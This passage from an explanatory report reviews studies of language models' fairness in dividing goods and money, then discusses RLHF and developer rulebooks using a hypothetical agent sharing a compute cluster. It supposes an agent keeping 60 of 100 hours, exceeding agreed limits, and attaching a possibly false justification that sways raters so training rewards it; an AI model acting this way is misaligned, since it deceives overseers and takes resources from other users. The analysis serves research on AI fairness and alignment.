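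The models' choices about swapping bundles also differed from people's. When a swap would have left both pirates at least as well off, people took it less than half the time, while every model took it more than 80% of the time. People sometimes made swaps that helped another pirate at their own expense, but most models never did. Han and colleagues describe the models' behaviour as more self-interested. However, the models had no stake in the treasure and were not told to consider the other pirates, so they may have answered as if the task were to find the most valuable bundle.

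The written reasoning of three of the models gives some support for that reading. When they could see only their own bundle and were asked whether it was acceptable, they mostly checked whether it was worth a quarter of the total. When asked whether they wanted to swap, they mostly considered only their own payoff, unless the division was envy-free. Another language model classified this reasoning, and a second one agreed with its classifications 78% of the time. If these results carry over to the cluster, an agent's standard of fairness could depend on how someone words its task.

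Instructions about character also affected which bundles the model accepted. Gemini 2.5 Pro normally accepted every bundle worth at least half of the treasure, but it accepted only 37% of them when the researchers gave it a generous persona. This suggests that it could treat a share as too large for itself. The finding is the study's most relevant to a self-favouring agent, but the model was only judging bundles it was offered in a story. An agent that refuses a large share there may still not leave hours for others when it controls the cluster.

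A strict fairness standard can also carry risks. Han and colleagues warn that a model negotiating for someone could reject a deal the person would have accepted, leaving everyone worse off.

### Fine-tuning on human answers

Han and colleagues tried the obvious remedy of training models on people's judgments. They trained Phi-4 and Gemma-3 on 1,190 human answers and tested them on 310 answers to new scenarios. They used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce the answers directly, without a reward model.

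| Version of the task | Phi-4 before | Phi-4 after | Gemma-3 before | Gemma-3 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own bundle only, "acceptable?" | 56% | 79% | 33% | 70% |
| All bundles, "acceptable?" | 27% | 79% | 79% | 79% |
| All bundles, swap? | 81% | 88% | 70% | 16% |
| All bundles and others' values, "acceptable?" | 6% | 64% | 38% | 64% |
| All bundles and others' values, swap? | 61% | 54% | 58% | 18% |
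| All versions | 46% | 73% | 56% | 50% |

Phi-4's overall accuracy rose by 27 percentage points, but the improvement is misleading. When all bundles were visible, the model learned to always answer "yes" when asked whether a share was acceptable. People usually say yes to that question, so the model scored well without distinguishing fair shares from unfair ones. Gemma-3's final scores in those two versions are identical to Phi-4's, so it probably learned to do the same. It also became much worse at predicting swaps.

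For comparison, always giving the most common human answer to each question would have scored 81% on the test. That figure overstates the best achievable score, because the most common answer partly reflects chance when each question has so few answers. If four people each tossed a coin, the most common result would still match 69% of their tosses on average.

Han and colleagues conclude that there is too little data to teach a model genuine fairness judgments, and they don't attribute the problem to supervised fine-tuning in general. More data would help a model tell fair shares from unfair ones, but if each division had a single "correct" answer, the model would still learn to ignore minority views. The researchers therefore call for training methods that preserve the range of human views.

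### What models do when they divide

Models seem to apply different standards when judging a share and when choosing a division. In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, Hosseini and Khanna (2025) asked four models from 2024 to divide goods among other people, using problems that Herreiner and Puppe had given to human participants. Each model answered each problem 100 times.

One problem had three goods and 5 units of money for three people, who valued the goods as follows.

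| | Good 1 | Good 2 | Good 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 45 | 30 | 25 |
| Person 2 | 35 | 40 | 25 |
| Person 3 | 50 | 5 | 45 |

If person 1 gets good 1, person 2 gets good 2 and the money, and person 3 gets good 3, everyone ends up with 45. Person 3 would still rather have good 1, so the division is equal but not envy-free. Giving the money to person 3 instead removes the envy but leaves them with 45, 40 and 50, respectively. People proposed the equal division 55% of the time and the envy-free one 13% of the time. GPT-4o proposed the equal division in 8% of its answers and Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 never proposed it.

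The models' explanations suggest that they often failed to find equal divisions rather than rejecting them. They tended to give each good to whoever valued it most, one at a time, and they made logical errors. When Hosseini and Khanna offered a menu of finished divisions, GPT-4o chose the perfectly equal one in more than 60% of its answers to each problem, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet usually chose it too. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 almost never did, so difficulty finding an equal division can't explain their choices.

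The researchers also made the model one of the recipients. Human participants had divided goods in much the same way whether or not they would get a share. The models' divisions changed, but inconsistently, with some favouring the model and others sacrificing its share. This setup is closer to the cluster agent's position than judging a pirate's bundle is, though the scenario was again imagined.

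Cookson and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on many more random problems. They told the models to divide goods "fairly" among other people and compared the results with those of an algorithm that maximises the product of everyone's values. They scored each division on how close it came to EF1. If Ana values her own bundle at 20 and Ben's bundle, without its best good, at 80, the division scores at most 20/80, or 25%.

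| Who divided the goods | Closeness to EF1 | Share of the highest possible total value |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35% | 92% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36% | 94% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 17% | 94% |
| Algorithm | 100% | 86% |

The models achieved a high total at the expense of people who got little. The results were nearly the same whether they were dividing objects among people, heirlooms among siblings or machines among teams. Asking for EF1 by name helped somewhat. When the researchers presented EF1 as a pure mathematical problem, without mentioning fairness or goods, GPT-4o and Gemini kept to it more consistently, but Claude still favoured the total.

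These results may exaggerate how strongly the models favor a high total. In the random problems, some people's values added up to more than others', so giving each good to whoever valued it most could leave someone with almost nothing. The models came closer to EF1 on real problems from Spliddit, where everyone's values add up to 1,000. Cookson and colleagues also told the models to return only the division, without reasoning. A model that can't work through the problem may fall back on the simple rule that Hosseini and Khanna saw in their models' explanations.

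Araujo and Uhlig's ultimatum games come closest to showing how an AI divides something when it also receives a share. On average, GPT-5 mini offered the other player 7.5% of the money, Gemma 3 offered 23%, DeepSeek 33%, the larger Llama model 44%, Mistral 62% and the smaller Llama 68%. The larger Llama's offers varied greatly with whom it was playing for. The researchers estimate that it gave away about 92% of $10 when it played for itself against another AI, but only about 20% when it advised a person. How generous an agent seems with its own share may therefore reveal little about how it will treat Ben when its operator stands to gain.

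### Whether human feedback is the cause

Araujo and Uhlig suggest that RLHF makes some models too polite to bargain well. This is plausible, because raters who reward helpful and agreeable answers could teach a model to concede. The models' written reasons suggest another explanation, since many treated rejection as the main danger and gave money away to avoid it. Mistral's stated reason for keeping $1 and offering $9 was to secure some payment. A model could make this mistake by reasoning badly about risk, even if RLHF had not made it too polite.

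RLHF also can't explain the whole pattern. All the models except DeepSeek were tuned to follow instructions, yet their offers ranged from almost nothing to more than two-thirds. They differed in size, training text and tuning, and any of these could have produced the range.

None of the four studies isolates the effect of human feedback. Han and colleagues compared models before and after fine-tuning, but they trained the models to copy answers rather than to earn a reward. Researchers could isolate the effect by training two copies of one model. One copy's rewards would come from people's comparisons of how fair different divisions are, and the other's from the same number of comparisons on an unrelated subject. Both copies would then divide the cluster's hours. If they divided them differently, the fairness comparisons would be the likely cause.

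The four studies also didn't train a model on people's ratings of divisions in which an AI keeps too much. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, if 90% of raters preferred the equal division to the agent's 60/20/20 plan, the reward gap would be ln 9, or about 2.2. With a β of 0.1, a model that began at even odds would almost never choose its own plan after training on this reward.

The reward depends on how the plan looks to raters. Suppose the agent adds a note that its 60-hour job will produce software for everyone, and 60% of raters now prefer its plan. Training would push the model to keep the 60 hours 98% of the time, whether or not the note was true. Developers would need raters who can check what the hours were for, and comparisons that pair the same division with true and false justifications.

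### Rules that developers write themselves

Developers can also set a standard directly, without inferring it from votes. OpenAI does this in its public *Model Spec*, which describes how its models should behave. The 2025 version described the assistant as a tool for empowering users and developers, within limits meant to prevent harm. On 29 October 2026, the company reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that faithfulness to human intent is the foundation of the framework.

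The new version limits what a model may do for its user. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes an example in which a user tells a model to get a $150 flight-change fee cancelled by any means. The model learns that the airline makes exceptions only for bereaved passengers. It must not invent a death in the family, and has to admit that it failed. This rule stops the model from lying to an outsider for its user's benefit, but doesn't require it to give the outsider a fair share.

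Clubic also describes a spending rule. The model should agree on limits with the user before it books a business trip, such as a maximum of $4,000 and 24 hours to finish, and must stay within them even if exceeding them would benefit the user. Similarly, an agent that had agreed to use 20 hours of the cluster should not take 60, even if its job turned out to need them. This works only if someone has set a limit that takes Ana and Ben into account. If an operator had authorised 60 hours, the agent could have used them all without exceeding its limit, leaving Ana and Ben with 20 hours each.

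The principle on side effects seems more relevant to people in Ana's position, since their lost hours are a side effect of the operator's job. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that controlling and communicating side effects is now a user-level principle. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, points out that it used to be a root-level principle and that users can explicitly override user-level ones. The change may have little practical effect, given what users could already authorise. But a rule that protects other people is weaker if the person who gains from breaking it can override it, unless the rules on harm still apply.

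Anthropic's equivalent for its Claude models is a constitution, written mainly by Amanda Askell. In *Claude's constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith present it as an attempt to help powerful AI models embody the best in humanity. thezvi contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with the Model Spec's principles and rules of action. An explicit rule has an advantage on a shared cluster because Ana can check the log against it. Good character could help in cases that no rule covers, but Ana would have to trust the agent's judgment about its own share.

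Describing how a model should behave in a document doesn't guarantee that it will behave that way. Infobae reports that OpenAI warns its models don't yet fully reflect the Model Spec, and that the company is exploring new ways to train them on it. Values such as care also don't determine how many hours Ana should get, so someone still has to choose whether to divide the hours equally or by contribution.

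The developer need not make that choice alone. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* describes Collective Constitutional AI, a project that drew its principles from public deliberation. The resulting model showed less bias on nine social dimensions and did as well as before on standard tests, including mathematics. People could use a similar process to agree on a limit for agents that share a resource, such as a rule that an agent may keep no more than its operator contributed.
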